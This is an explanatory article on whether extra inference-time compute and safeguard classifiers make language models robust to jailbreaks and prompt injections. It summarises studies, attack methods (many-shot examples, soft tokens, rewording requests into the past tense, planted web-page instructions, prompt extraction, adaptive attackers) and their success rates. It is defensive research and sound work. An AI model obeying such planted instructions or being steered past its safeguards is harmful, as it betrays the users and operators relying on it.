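# Inference-time compute as the price of adversarial robustness in deployed language models

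## Background: attacks, reasoning models and safeguard classifiers

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning system to keep working as intended when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. For language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, failures range from giving dangerous technical advice to leaking a user's private data. For about a decade, researchers tried to improve robustness mainly through training, the process that produces the model. Since early 2025, developers have also tried to improve it with inference-time compute, the computation a finished model uses to handle a request. They can let the model work for longer before it answers, or run additional models that check its inputs and outputs. Both methods raise the cost of every request, including those from people who mean no harm.

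### What a token costs

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It writes an answer one token at a time, each time using all the text so far to compute which token is likely to come next. For each token, every parameter (a number set during training) takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) therefore estimates that a model with N parameters performs about 2N operations per token, plus a usually smaller term that grows with the length of the text. Training takes about 6N operations per token, because the computation must also run backward to work out how each parameter should change.

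For a whole response the estimate becomes

$$\text{operations} \approx 2N \, n_{\text{out}}$$

where $n_{\text{out}}$ is the number of generated tokens. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) uses this form and counts only active parameters in N, since many current models use just a part of their parameters for each token. Take a model with 70 billion active parameters. Each token needs about 140 billion operations, so an answer of 500 tokens needs about 70 trillion. If the model first writes 4,500 tokens of working, the total rises to 700 trillion, ten times as much, for an answer that looks no longer to the user.

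This figure is rough because it leaves out attention, the step that relates each token to the earlier ones, whose computation grows with the square of the text's length. It also treats arithmetic as the only bottleneck. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) adds the other main bottleneck, which is that the chip has to fetch the parameters from memory. The time per token depends on whichever takes longer, the fetching or the arithmetic. Operators therefore process many requests together so that they share one fetch, which means the same thousand extra tokens can cost more on a quiet server than on a busy one.

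A reasoning model adds the 4,500 tokens of working in the example. Developers train such a model to write out intermediate steps, called the reasoning trace, before it answers, and they often hide the trace from the user. The reasoning effort, a setting or token limit, controls how long the trace may get. "Thinking longer" means generating a longer trace. Reasoning effort is interesting as a defense because an operator can change it from one request to the next without retraining anything.

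### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to make a model produce output its rules forbid. In one harmless case, Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, got Microsoft's Bing Chat to print its hidden instructions. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* classifies the incident as prompt injection. Usage of the terms varies, but under the stricter definitions it was a jailbreak because the attacker was the user.

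In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party rather than the user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes a person who asks an assistant to find apartments that meet certain criteria. Someone has planted an instruction in one listing for the assistant to pick that listing regardless of the user's preferences. If the attack works, the user gets a worse recommendation and has no obvious way of knowing it.

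A language model can obey instructions in an apartment listing because it processes commands and data alike, as one sequence of tokens from which it predicts the next. A database engine treats the two differently, and programmers can enforce the separation. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, concludes from this difference that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection and should design their systems on that assumption.

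The two attacks also call for different defenses. Refusing is often the right response to a jailbreak, but it is not enough against a prompt injection. An agent (a model that acts through tools such as a browser or an email account) that abandons the apartment search has also failed its user, as He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. They therefore measure how often the agent completes the attacker's task, and how often it completes the user's task with and without an attack.

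### Counting successes

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the behavior sought. Interpreting it requires knowing the attack and the number of tries. If a single try at a forbidden request has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of K tries works is $1 - 0.99^K$, which for 392 tries is 98%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, discuss a published comparison in which one jailbreak method got 392 responses per request and its rival got one. The first scored 89% and the second 31%, but with such unequal numbers of tries, these scores are almost no help in judging which method is better. They also sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to the small model Llama 2 7B Chat. With 50 tries per request and a high setting for randomness, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best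 of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, though that study used a different judge to decide which attempts succeeded.

Another source of error is the judge, usually another language model, that decides whether an answer counts as a success. Its mistakes can differ from one target to the next. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two systems both have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%. They also show that a precise criterion isn't necessarily a sensible one, using the deliberately silly example of a rule that counts any response containing the word "hibiscus" as a safety failure.

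*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) counts only cases that the model handled correctly before the attack. Without this filter, a weak model's ordinary mistakes would make it look vulnerable to attack.

The largest distortion comes from the choice between fixed and adaptive attacks. A fixed attack is a list of prompts written in advance. An adaptive attacker revises the attack based on how the defended system responds, so each failed attempt reveals a little more about what the defense blocks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, ran adaptive attacks against 12 published defenses. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, whereas most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. Against two defenses that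 rearrange or mark up the prompt, a benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

He and colleagues found a smaller gap for prompt injection. On Qwen3-4B, a small model, the most successful attack against each defense had an average success rate of 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. Some of that difference may come from selection, because they ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 cases chosen for being vulnerable. There is little doubt, though, that adaptive attacks succeed more often. In September 2026, *Self-Evolving Defense* reported that two adaptive jailbreak methods had defeated both defenses tested, including Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier for harmful content. A low success rate for a fixed list of attacks is therefore weak evidence of robustness, whatever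 the defense and however much compute went into it.

### Adversarial training and its limits

Before 2025 the leading approach was to train the model on attacks. Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that make the model's average error as small as possible. Adversarial training replaces the average error with the average worst-case error:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{t \in T} L\big(f_\theta(t(x)),\, y\big)\Big]$$

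Here x is an input and y the correct output for it, both drawn from a collection of examples D. The model is $f_\theta$, and the loss L is a number that grows as the model's output departs from y. T is the set of changes an attacker may make to the input without changing the correct output. The inner maximum represents an attacker choosing the change in T that makes the loss largest, and the outer minimum represents the developer choosing parameters θ that keep the loss small even under that change. In practice, the developer takes some examples, uses them to attack the current model, trains on the results and repeats.

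Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made this objective the center of their work on image classifiers in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, they ran seven attack steps for every training step. Each attack step needs its own pass through the network, so training took roughly eight times the usual computation. Accuracy on ordinary images was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for a network trained normally, but the network still classified 45.8% of images correctly under the strongest attack they tried. They called that figure far from satisfactory.

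Adversarial training often lowers accuracy on normal inputs, but not always. When Howe and colleagues applied it to language models that classify text, accuracy on those inputs usually held steady or improved. Five rounds of training cut attack success on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%.

The deeper difficulty is specifying T. For images, a researcher can define it as, for instance, every picture in which no pixel has changed by more than a small amount. For language, T would have to contain every paraphrase, translation and fictional framing that leaves the forbidden request intact, and nobody can list those. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) compare the resulting practice to whack-a-mole, because developers train against the attacks they know and attackers find new ones. Howe and colleagues found that the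 protection can be narrow. They trained models against adversarial strings placed at the end of a prompt. The larger models kept most of their resistance when the string was moved to 90% of the way through the prompt, but no model of any size resisted reliably when it was moved to the beginning.

Another hope was that models would become more robust as they grew, just as they had gained many other abilities. The evidence before 2025 was discouraging. Howe and colleagues tested models from 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters, without any safety training, on six classification tasks. On movie reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, a model 50 times larger than another did worse. On a task that compares the lengths of two words, size made no difference. They concluded in 2024 that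 larger models tend to be modestly more robust, but not reliably so. They also found that, for any given model size, attackers gained an advantage when both sides doubled their compute. Zaremba and colleagues cite another 2024 study in which models with more pretraining (the initial, general stage of training) did worse on jailbreak benchmarks. They also quote the security researcher Nicholas Carlini on the state of the field: "we wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere."

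### From training to serving

Two papers posted to arXiv on 31 January 2025 moved the compute used for robustness from training to serving. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI did no adversarial training for the tasks they studied. They let reasoning models reason for longer, and many attacks succeeded less often, though there were important exceptions. *Constitutional Classifiers*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), added safeguard classifiers, which are separate models that score inputs and outputs for harm and can block them. The classifiers were meant to stop universal jailbreaks, single prompting strategies that work on most forbidden questions in a domain. They learn from examples that a language model generates from written rules. Anthropic's announcement of the work, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the simple example of a rule that allows recipes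 for mustard but not for mustard gas. The classifiers increased the compute needed to serve the model by 23.7%. That figure is now outdated, since *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a fortyfold reduction against its own baseline.

The change affects budgets because a developer pays for adversarial training once per model, plus again whenever a new class of attack requires another round, and can spread the expense over all later use. Inference-time compute adds a cost to every request. Erdil estimates that running models costs about as much as training them, and in some cases more, so a defense that raises serving costs by a quarter is a large expense for a popular product. However, the operator can adjust inference-time spending at any time and spend more on requests that seem to need it.

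Anyone who deploys a model this way needs to know how much the extra compute reduces attack success, for which attacks and after how many tries. They also need to know how many more tokens it uses, how much delay it adds and how many false refusals (harmless requests blocked by the defense) it causes. A classifier leaves the guarded model's capability unchanged, but longer thinking also improves performance on ordinary tasks, as Zaremba and colleagues stress. A drop in attack success may therefore show that the model has become better at keeping to its rules, or only that it has become better at whatever task the experimenters set. This makes it unclear whether robustness from longer thinking is a safety property or a by-product of capability that would disappear on a task where greater capability also helps the attacker.

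## Measuring how extra thinking changes attack success

Zaremba and colleagues ran their experiments on o1-preview and o1-mini, two of OpenAI's earliest reasoning models. Newer models have replaced both, but the design is still a good template for testing whether longer thinking makes a model harder to attack. The experimenter picks a task with a checkable right answer and gives the attacker a budget, such as a limit on prompt length, queries or optimization steps. At each attacker budget, the experimenter varies only the model's reasoning effort, then plots attack success against both the budget and the effort.

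The result is a grid, with the defender's compute along the bottom, the attacker's budget up the side and a color for the success rate. A single curve at one attacker budget would tell a defender much less, because attackers can usually buy success with more tries. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes earlier measurements in which the average attack success rate (ASR) after k tries followed a power law:

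$$-\log \mathrm{ASR}(k) \approx a\,k^{-b}$$

The constants a and b depend on the model and the attack. With a = 2.3 and b = 0.5, values chosen only for illustration, an attack that succeeds 10% of the time on one try succeeds 79% of the time within 100 tries. A defender wants to learn from the grid how much more effort the attacker needs to get back to the same success rate after the model starts thinking longer.

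Zaremba and colleagues raised the models' reasoning effort with the same control that OpenAI uses to improve ordinary performance. They did no adversarial training and, outside the image experiments, added no defensive prompting, but the models had already gone through safety training. According to OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), developers taught the o-series models the text of the company's safety rules and trained them to reason about those rules before answering. This training matters little when the prompt states the rule, but a good deal for forbidden requests, where the model has to remember the rule.

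Most of the plots show results by the compute that the model actually spent, and some cells are gray because they contain too few samples. An experimenter can set the requested effort, but the amount spent also depends on how hard the question is, and some attacks aim to shorten or waste the thinking. Comparing short traces with long ones therefore partly compares different questions. To avoid this problem, anyone repeating the measurement should group results by requested effort and report the tokens spent at each level.

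### Arithmetic with an untrusted span

In the core experiment, the prompt tells the model to ignore everything between two tags and then asks a math question. The attacker can write anything between the tags except the closing tag. The questions are additions, multiplications or problems from MATH, a standard benchmark. (The paper's text describes two-digit numbers for the first two, but its captions describe four-digit ones.) The attacker wants the model to answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. The three question types and three goals give nine combinations, and a program can check success in all of them. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) calls an instruction like the one about the tags a security specification, meaning a directive to resist the attacker's part of the input.

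One attack fills the span with many examples of the wrong behavior, exploiting in-context learning, the tendency of language models to pick up and continue patterns in the prompt. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that the negative log-likelihood of the unwanted response, a measure of how improbable the model finds it, follows a power law in the number of examples. Zaremba and colleagues measured the attacker's budget as the length of the examples in tokens. Longer attacks succeeded more often, but at any fixed length the success rate tended to zero as the model thought more. One published trace suggests why. The model considers continuing a long run of 42s, then recognizes that they are all inside the span it should ignore, multiplies 66 by 53 and answers 3,498.

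That attack is fixed. To test an adaptive one, the experimenters built a program in which a smaller reasoning model writes an attack, receives a description of how the target responded, and tries again until it succeeds or has made 25 attempts. More thinking by the target also lowered this attack's success rate on the arithmetic tasks. These plots may mislead, however, because their horizontal axis shows the target's compute over the attacker's whole run. If that figure is a total, a run of 25 failures uses more compute than a success on the first try, even at the same effort setting. Failure would then correlate with more thinking even if thinking did not improve robustness.

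The most powerful attack on arithmetic used soft tokens. The attacker has access to the model's parameters and inserts arbitrary vectors where the model would normally process words, then adjusts them by gradient descent until the model gives the desired answer. Customers who reach a model through an ordinary interface can't do this, so Zaremba and colleagues treat the results as a possible upper limit on attack success. They optimized the vectors on one set of problems and tested them on another. With no cap on their size, the vectors grew to more than 1,000 times their normal length, and adding more of them soon brought success close to 100%. With a cap, longer thinking made attacks less successful, although attacks with enough vectors still succeeded at the highest effort tested. The cap also made optimization harder, so a better attacker might succeed more often under the same cap.

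The model was most vulnerable to soft-token attacks when the question was hard and the attacker's goal was easy. In one trace, it correctly solves a factoring problem, getting 259, and writes that it should ignore the tagged text, but then gives the attacker's answer, 42.

### Web pages and images

A test of prompt injection was closer to real use. The model received a factual question that is hard to answer from memory and a web page containing the answer. The experimenters planted an instruction in the page telling the model to output one fixed word instead, and varied how many times the instruction appeared. With enough thinking, the attack success rate fell to zero in most settings. In a second version, the model received a series of web results, with the planted instruction in the last one. The success rate again approached zero above a certain amount of compute, and raising the number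 of copies from 1 to 256 made little difference.

This is encouraging for agents, but the attack was fairly easy to spot. The correct answer remained on the page, and the word the attacker wanted had nothing to do with the question. The planted apartment listing, where the wrong answer looks like a good one, would probably be harder to recognize. The success rate also measures only whether the model produced the attacker's word, so a model that avoided it but got the question wrong would count as a successful defense.

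The weakest result came from images, where a version of o1 that accepts images had to name the object in each picture. Some pictures came from Attack-Bard, a set of 200 images with small changes that researchers had optimized to fool other vision models. Attack success fell only from 46% at low effort to 39% at the highest, according to McDonald and colleagues' reading of the published plot. Zaremba and colleagues also tested the unaltered images, and accuracy on those rose too, staying between about 88% and 93%. Since the gains are similar in size, the model may simply have become a little better at classifying pictures, with or without an attack.

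McDonald and colleagues suspected that thinking did so little because the model had already lost the relevant information before it began to reason. To illustrate this, they had three vision models describe an altered photograph of an American coot, a black water bird. They then asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model from Anthropic, to name the category from the descriptions alone. The model without adversarial training described a person swimming, and Claude answered "seashore" at both low and high effort. Claude got the right answer only from the description by the model with the most adversarial training, and only at high effort. This example is only one photograph, but in their larger tests too, step-by-step reasoning clearly helped on attacked images only for models that had gone through adversarial training. They conclude that inference-time compute helps more when the training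 data resembles the attacked input.

### Why success can rise before it falls

On some arithmetic tasks, a little extra thinking made the attack succeed more often, and the success rate fell only with further thinking. This happened when the attacker wanted the model to output seven times the correct answer. In OpenAI's summary of the work, Zaremba and colleagues explain that the model needs some compute to do what the attacker wants. For instance, it can't give the correct answer plus one unless it can find the correct answer.

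A simple way to write this is to split attack success at thinking time t into two probabilities:

$$P_{\text{success}}(t) = P_{\text{able}}(t) \times P_{\text{obeys}}(t)$$

An attack's success rate is the product of two probabilities: the chance that the model can carry out the attacker's instruction, which rises with thinking, and the chance that a model able to carry it out does so, which falls. As an invented example, suppose the two are 20% and 90% with very little thinking, which gives 18% success. With moderate thinking they might be 90% and 60%, giving 54%, and with a lot of thinking 100% and 5%, giving 5%. The success rate can therefore rise and then fall even though the model's resistance improves throughout.

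A low success rate at minimal effort may therefore mean only that the model is too weak to produce the output the attacker wants. Howe and colleagues dropped cases the model got wrong before the attack, but this filter isn't quite enough, since a model may be able to solve a problem and still fail to multiply the result by seven. A better control would be to ask the model openly for the attacker's output at each effort level and measure how often it succeeds.

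### What 40 human attackers found

Zaremba and colleagues also had 40 red-teamers (people who probe a system for weaknesses) attack o1-preview at five effort levels. The red-teamers tried to make the model break its rules on erotic content, illicit behavior, extremist content and self-harm, without knowing which level they faced. The experimenters randomized the order of the levels and rotated people between batches so that a skilled attacker would not distort the result for any one level.

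In the first phase, the red-teamers worked until they had 20 successful prompts at each of the five levels. In the second, the experimenters tested each level on the 80 prompts that had succeeded at the other four. The third column below is the inverse of the second and gives a rough guide to the chance that a single attempt worked.

| Effort level | Average attempts per success | Implied chance per attempt | Transferred prompts that worked |
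|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 | 9.1% | 36% |
| 2 | 16.8 | 6.0% | 30% |
| 3 | 15.6 | 6.4% | 21% |
| 4 | 15.9 | 6.3% | 20% |
| 5 | 22.6 | 4.4% | 19% |

The number of attempts needed per successful attack roughly doubled from the lowest level to the highest. Twenty successes took about 220 attempts at level 1 and about 450 at level 5. The change was uneven, though, as levels 2 to 4 required nearly the same number of attempts, and levels 3 to 5 had nearly the same results on transferred prompts.

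The averages are also uncertain because each level has only 20 successes. If every attempt at a given level had the same independent chance of working, the standard error would be about 2.3 attempts at level 1 and 4.9 at level 5. The gap of 11.6 attempts would then be about twice its standard error, which is reasonable evidence of an improvement but poor evidence of its exact size. This calculation is rough because people learn from their failures, so real attempts are not independent.

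The rates in the transfer column also come from a different set of 80 prompts at each level. The prompts tested at level 1 had succeeded at higher settings, while those tested at level 5 had succeeded at lower ones. If higher settings take stronger prompts to beat, level 1 had the harder test. This could exaggerate the fall from 36% to 19%, but it could hardly produce a fall if effort made no difference. Rerunning all 100 prompts at all five levels would have given a cleaner comparison.

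A doubling is much less than the arithmetic results might suggest. At the highest effort level in the campaign, a person still succeeded after about 23 attempts on average, which someone determined could make in an afternoon.

### What the missing token counts prevent

The paper doesn't give the cost to a developer of using level 5 in the table. It numbers the five levels without reporting their token counts, and the compute axes on its plots are logarithmic and have no units. Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate a price per unit of robustness from this information.

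The missing figure makes a large difference. Let $n_1$ and $n_5$ be the average tokens per request at the lowest and highest levels. One measure of the exchange rate is

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\ln(22.6/11.0)}{\ln(n_5/n_1)} = \frac{0.72}{\ln(n_5/n_1)}$$

which compares the growth in the attacker's work with the growth in the defender's tokens. If level 5 used twice as many tokens as level 1, ε would be about 1, and the attacker's work would grow in proportion to the defender's spending. If it used 16 times as many, ε would be about 0.26, and each doubling of the token bill would buy only 20% more attempts. Both are consistent with everything in the table. The first would be a good bargain for many products and the second a poor one.

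The attacker's compute needs to be measured too. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) proposes measuring an attack by the operations it uses rather than by its number of tries. The total covers the target model, any attacking model, any gradient calculations and the judge. On Qwen2.5-7B, an open model that doesn't produce a reasoning trace, ready-made jailbreak templates took an average of 23 trillion operations per prompt to reach a 50% success rate. An attack in which another model rewrites the prompt took 39 trillion, and a gradient-based search took 400 trillion. Comparing success rates after ten steps of each attack would hide these differences in compute.

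Their method needs an adjustment for reasoning models because it counts the target's output as part of the attack's cost. A model that thinks ten times longer will therefore look more expensive to attack even if attacks succeed just as often. When an attacker plants an instruction in a web page, the victim or the operator pays for those tokens. A usable measurement would separate what the defender spends per request from what the attacker spends per success.

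### Clear rules and arguable ones

The results on forbidden requests are mixed. Zaremba and colleagues took 60 requests that violated OpenAI's policies from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark of harmful requests and known jailbreaks. They combined each request with 35 jailbreaks and averaged the scores of the worst tenth of the responses, which approximates an attacker who knows in advance which jailbreaks work best. Robustness on this measure rose almost steadily with compute. But the plot covers o1-mini, o1-preview and the full o1, so differences between the models may account for some of the rise. The test was also limited to a fixed list of jailbreaks.

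Extra thinking gave almost no protection when the automated attacker could freely rewrite the same kind of request. The attacker succeeded within a few tries at every level of compute. The attack with many examples succeeded less than 5% of the time on the original requests. When the experimenters put the requests into the past tense, it succeeded up to 25% of the time, and more thinking did not clearly reduce that rate.

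Zaremba and colleagues' explanation is that in many of these successful attacks, the model's answer broke no clear rule. One request asked how to plagiarize academic work without getting caught. The rewritten version asked how people had done so in the past, and the model replied with a general account of copying without attribution and paraphrasing without citation. The benchmark's grader counted that as a failure, but most universities publish the same information to warn their students. Many of the requests are similarly dual-use, meaning that the information has both harmful and legitimate uses. Once the attacker removes the signs of bad intent, the model's policy may call for an answer, and a model that thinks longer about the policy will still give one.

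This explanation is plausible but also convenient, because almost any remaining failure can be called an unclear case. Zaremba and colleagues support it with examples rather than a count of how many successes were real violations. Two other results make it more credible. When the researchers tested the same attack methods on an internal set of unambiguous rules, more thinking did reduce attack success, even though the attacker was just as free to write anything. In the human campaign, expert judges rather than an automatic grader decided what counted as a violation, and the model still did better at the highest effort level than at the lowest.

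*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows the later model o3 fully answering a dual-use request when the wording sounds neutral and refusing it when the wording sounds malicious, even though the information requested is the same. OpenAI's old policy on wrongdoing depended on whether the user seemed to want advice on committing it, and no amount of reasoning can reliably identify an intention that the prompt leaves out. OpenAI later replaced this rule with one based on whether the response would materially lower the barrier to harm. A question about the methods of car thieves, for example, may get a broad overview but not detailed instructions.

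In a controlled comparison, a model trained to judge its output was safer on dual-use requests than an otherwise matching model trained to refuse, and about equally safe on openly malicious ones. Longer thinking might be more useful under a rule about outputs, because the model can check its draft against the rule. The comparison did not test this, because it varied the training but not the reasoning effort.

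### Four conditions, and the one that thinking helps with

Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions that a model must meet to respond safely under attack:

1. It can separate its input into parts, so that it can tell data from instructions and one source of instructions from another.
2. A specification exists that lays down what the model should allow and how it should resolve conflicts.
3. The model knows the specification, either from its prompt or from training.
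4. The model can apply the specification to the case in front of it, including cases unlike anything in its training.

They say their work shows that inference-time compute helps with only the fourth condition, and does not fully solve even that one. They compare this to a legal system in which the specification is the law and the model is the judge. More time can make the judge more reliable, but it does not fix a badly written law.

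The conditions explain much of the variation in the results. In the arithmetic task, the experimenters met the first three by separating the data from the instructions with tags, writing the rule as a single clear sentence, and putting it in the prompt. The model only had to apply the rule, and thinking worked very well for that. The reworded misuse requests don't meet the second condition, because the rule doesn't settle how to handle them.

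In real prompt injections, such as those hidden in emails, the attacker's text usually isn't tagged to separate it from the rest of the input. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, made this point on his blog the day OpenAI published the paper by Zaremba and colleagues. He welcomed the results but noted that they don't solve the problem of instructions and data being mixed together.

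Developers have since worked on the first condition through training. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini to prioritize instructions from the system, then the developer, then the user, and lastly text from tools. This was again adversarial training, in which another model kept writing new attacks against GPT-5-Mini. Robustness against adaptive human red-teamers rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. Guo and colleagues left jailbreaks out of the training tasks because they are too ambiguous for a program to grade objectively, and the same ambiguity limited the benefit of thinking.

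Researchers can use reasoning traces to see which step fails. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) sorted failures by whether the model missed a relevant instruction in its reasoning, identified the instructions but resolved the conflict wrongly, or did both correctly and still gave a forbidden answer. The mix varied by model and task. As conversations grew longer, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B increasingly missed formatting rules, while on safety rules it mostly resolved the conflict wrongly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had few safety failures, and most of them came after correct reasoning.

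In a separate test, Kariyappa and Suh told Gemma-4-31B-IT to answer only in English and later asked it to answer in French. The model kept to English 61.7% of the time when one unrelated exchange separated the two instructions, and never when eight did. Yet when they asked it directly whether the instructions conflicted, it almost always answered correctly.

None of the four conditions specifically covers a model that reasons correctly and then answers wrongly, as o1 did when it found 259 and wrote 42. It isn't obvious that more reasoning before the answer would help, but checking the finished draft can catch the error. Kariyappa and Suh had models review their own drafts and rewrite any that broke a higher-priority instruction. As a separate task, the models looked for conflicts in the input. On GPT-5.3, the better of these checks cut violations by 86% under fixed attacks and 45% under adaptive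 ones.

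## Checking whether the gain carries over to another model or attack

Zaremba and colleagues tested only OpenAI's models and published no usable token counts. A developer who serves a different model, or expects a different attack, has to find out whether the gain appears there too and how much compute it takes. Both questions are easier to answer with open models, whose parameters anyone can download, because an experimenter can control the reasoning trace directly and count its tokens.

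### Budget forcing on 12 open models

The usual way to control the length of the trace is budget forcing. The experimenter sets a budget, say 1,000 tokens. If the model is still reasoning at that limit, the program inserts the marker that ends the trace, followed by "Final Answer:", and the model has to answer at once. If the model generates the end marker after only 600 tokens, the program removes it and adds "Wait," to prompt more reasoning. The method needs no retraining and keeps the number of tokens used close to the budget.

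Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, applied budget forcing to 12 open reasoning models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen, DeepSeek R1 and Phi models. The budgets ranged from 100 to 16,000 tokens. In the experiments relevant here, they judged only the final answer, assuming that the attacker can't see the reasoning trace.

The prompt injection test has 500 cases. In one, the model has to explain the legal implications of a passage about the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on corporate accounting. The passage ends with an unrelated request to say what a book is primarily made of, and the model passes if it ignores that request. The second test has 570 cases of prompt extraction, in which a user tries to make the model reveal confidential instructions. Each case contains a secret passcode, and the model passes if it doesn't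 reveal the passcode. The third test has 450 harmful requests from 45 categories, which the model should refuse.

The robustness of QwQ-32B, one of the larger models, rose from about 35% at 100 tokens to about 75% at 16,000 on prompt injection, and from about 60% to 80% on prompt extraction. Most of the other models also improved on both tests. The budget made almost no difference on harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of them at every budget.

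The gain carries over to smaller models from other developers, but under conditions nearly as favorable as those in OpenAI's arithmetic task. The injection prompts put the task and the data between separate tags and include a rule against ever treating the data as instructions. The extraction prompts include a ranking of instruction sources and a rule against revealing passwords. Wu and colleagues credit the improvement mainly to these explicit rules, which the model has more opportunity to identify and apply in a longer reasoning trace.

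The test was also easy for the defending model, because the attacks were fixed and at least one, a question about what books are made of, was barely an attack. A model could also pass without explaining the Act well, or at all. The low end of the scale is also a problem, because developers never intended a reasoning model to be forced to answer after 100 tokens. Part of the rise from 35% may therefore be recovery from the interruption. The same model might do better with thinking turned off than with thinking stopped at 100 tokens.

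### The price of a doubling

The token budgets make it possible to work out a price. Going from 100 to 16,000 tokens multiplies the budget by 160, which is about 7.3 doublings:

$$\log_2 \frac{16{,}000}{100} = \log_2 160 \approx 7.3$$

Dividing each gain by 7.3 gives the average number of percentage points that a doubling bought.

| Test | Model | Robust at 100 tokens | Robust at 16,000 tokens | Points per doubling |
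|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | QwQ-32B | about 35% | about 75% | 5.5 |
| Prompt extraction | QwQ-32B | about 60% | about 80% | 2.7 |
| Harmful requests | Qwen3-8B | about 70% | about 70% | 0 |

A steady gain per doubling means that each further point takes more tokens than the last. As an approximation, suppose QwQ-32B gained 5.5 points from every doubling on the injection test. Going from 100 to 200 tokens would then take about 18 extra tokens per point, and going from 8,000 to 16,000 would take about 1,500. Each token takes about 64 billion operations in a 32-billion-parameter model, so the last doubling adds roughly 500 trillion operations to every request, including the great majority that contain no attack.

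The tradeoff looks worse when measured by the attacker's effort. Attack success fell from 65% to 25%, so an attacker who drew prompts at random from the same set would need 2.6 times as many tries per success, while the defender used 160 times as many reasoning tokens. Here, the exchange rate ε used for the human red-teaming campaign, which compares the growth in the attacker's work with the growth in the defender's tokens, is about 0.19. Each doubling of the reasoning trace increases the attacker's work by about 14%.

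The effect can be even smaller for a current model facing a stronger attacker. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra against injections from the paper's trained attacking model. When GPT-5.6-Terra went from low to high effort, the attacker's success rate fell from 19.4% to 17.6% on one try and from 48.4% to 43.6% within ten.

### Injection tests that disagree

*The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Wu and colleagues. Its benchmark places instruction-like text inside reference material and measures whether the model gets distracted. In dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, thinking made the distraction worse across a wide range of sizes. It helped only in large mixture-of-experts models, which use a fraction of their parameters for each token. Many of the models that improved in Wu and colleagues' tests were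 dense, including QwQ-32B.

The prompts may explain part of the disagreement, since an explicit rule against following embedded instructions gives the model a rule to apply during a longer trace. The baselines also differ. *The Curse of Helpfulness* compares thinking with no thinking, while Wu and colleagues compare a long trace with a very short one. Both results could hold for the same model if its resistance starts fairly high with thinking off, drops when the program interrupts the trace at 100 tokens, and recovers only partly by 16,000. Testing all these settings on one set of prompts would show whether that happens.

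In *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026), turning thinking on made injections against agents based on Qwen-Flash more successful in nearly every scenario. So an operator who knows only that longer traces helped QwQ-32B can't infer that turning thinking on will help another model, or even that it will do no harm.

### A model has to understand the attacked input

McDonald and colleagues explained o1's weak image results by proposing that inference compute helps more when the training data resembles the attacked input. They generalized this explanation into the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH), which implies that a security specification can protect a model only if the model can still follow instructions while processing the attacked input.

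Researchers tested this on three versions of LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images. LLaVA-v1.5 had no adversarial training. For FARE-LLaVA-v1.5, developers had used altered images to lightly retrain the image encoder, the part that turns pixels into input for the language model. Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 had far more adversarial training, both of the encoder and of the whole model.

In one experiment, the model had to describe a photograph of baseball players with an insulting sentence written across it. An attacker with access to the model's parameters adjusted the pixels to make the model repeat the sentence. The experimenters ran the attack with and without a security specification telling the model to describe only the non-text parts of the image. The table gives the attacker's loss after 300 attack steps. The loss is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the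 insulting sentence.

| Model | Adversarial training | Loss without the specification | Loss with the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | none | 2.0 | attack succeeded |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | light | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | heavy | 12.4 | 21.1 |

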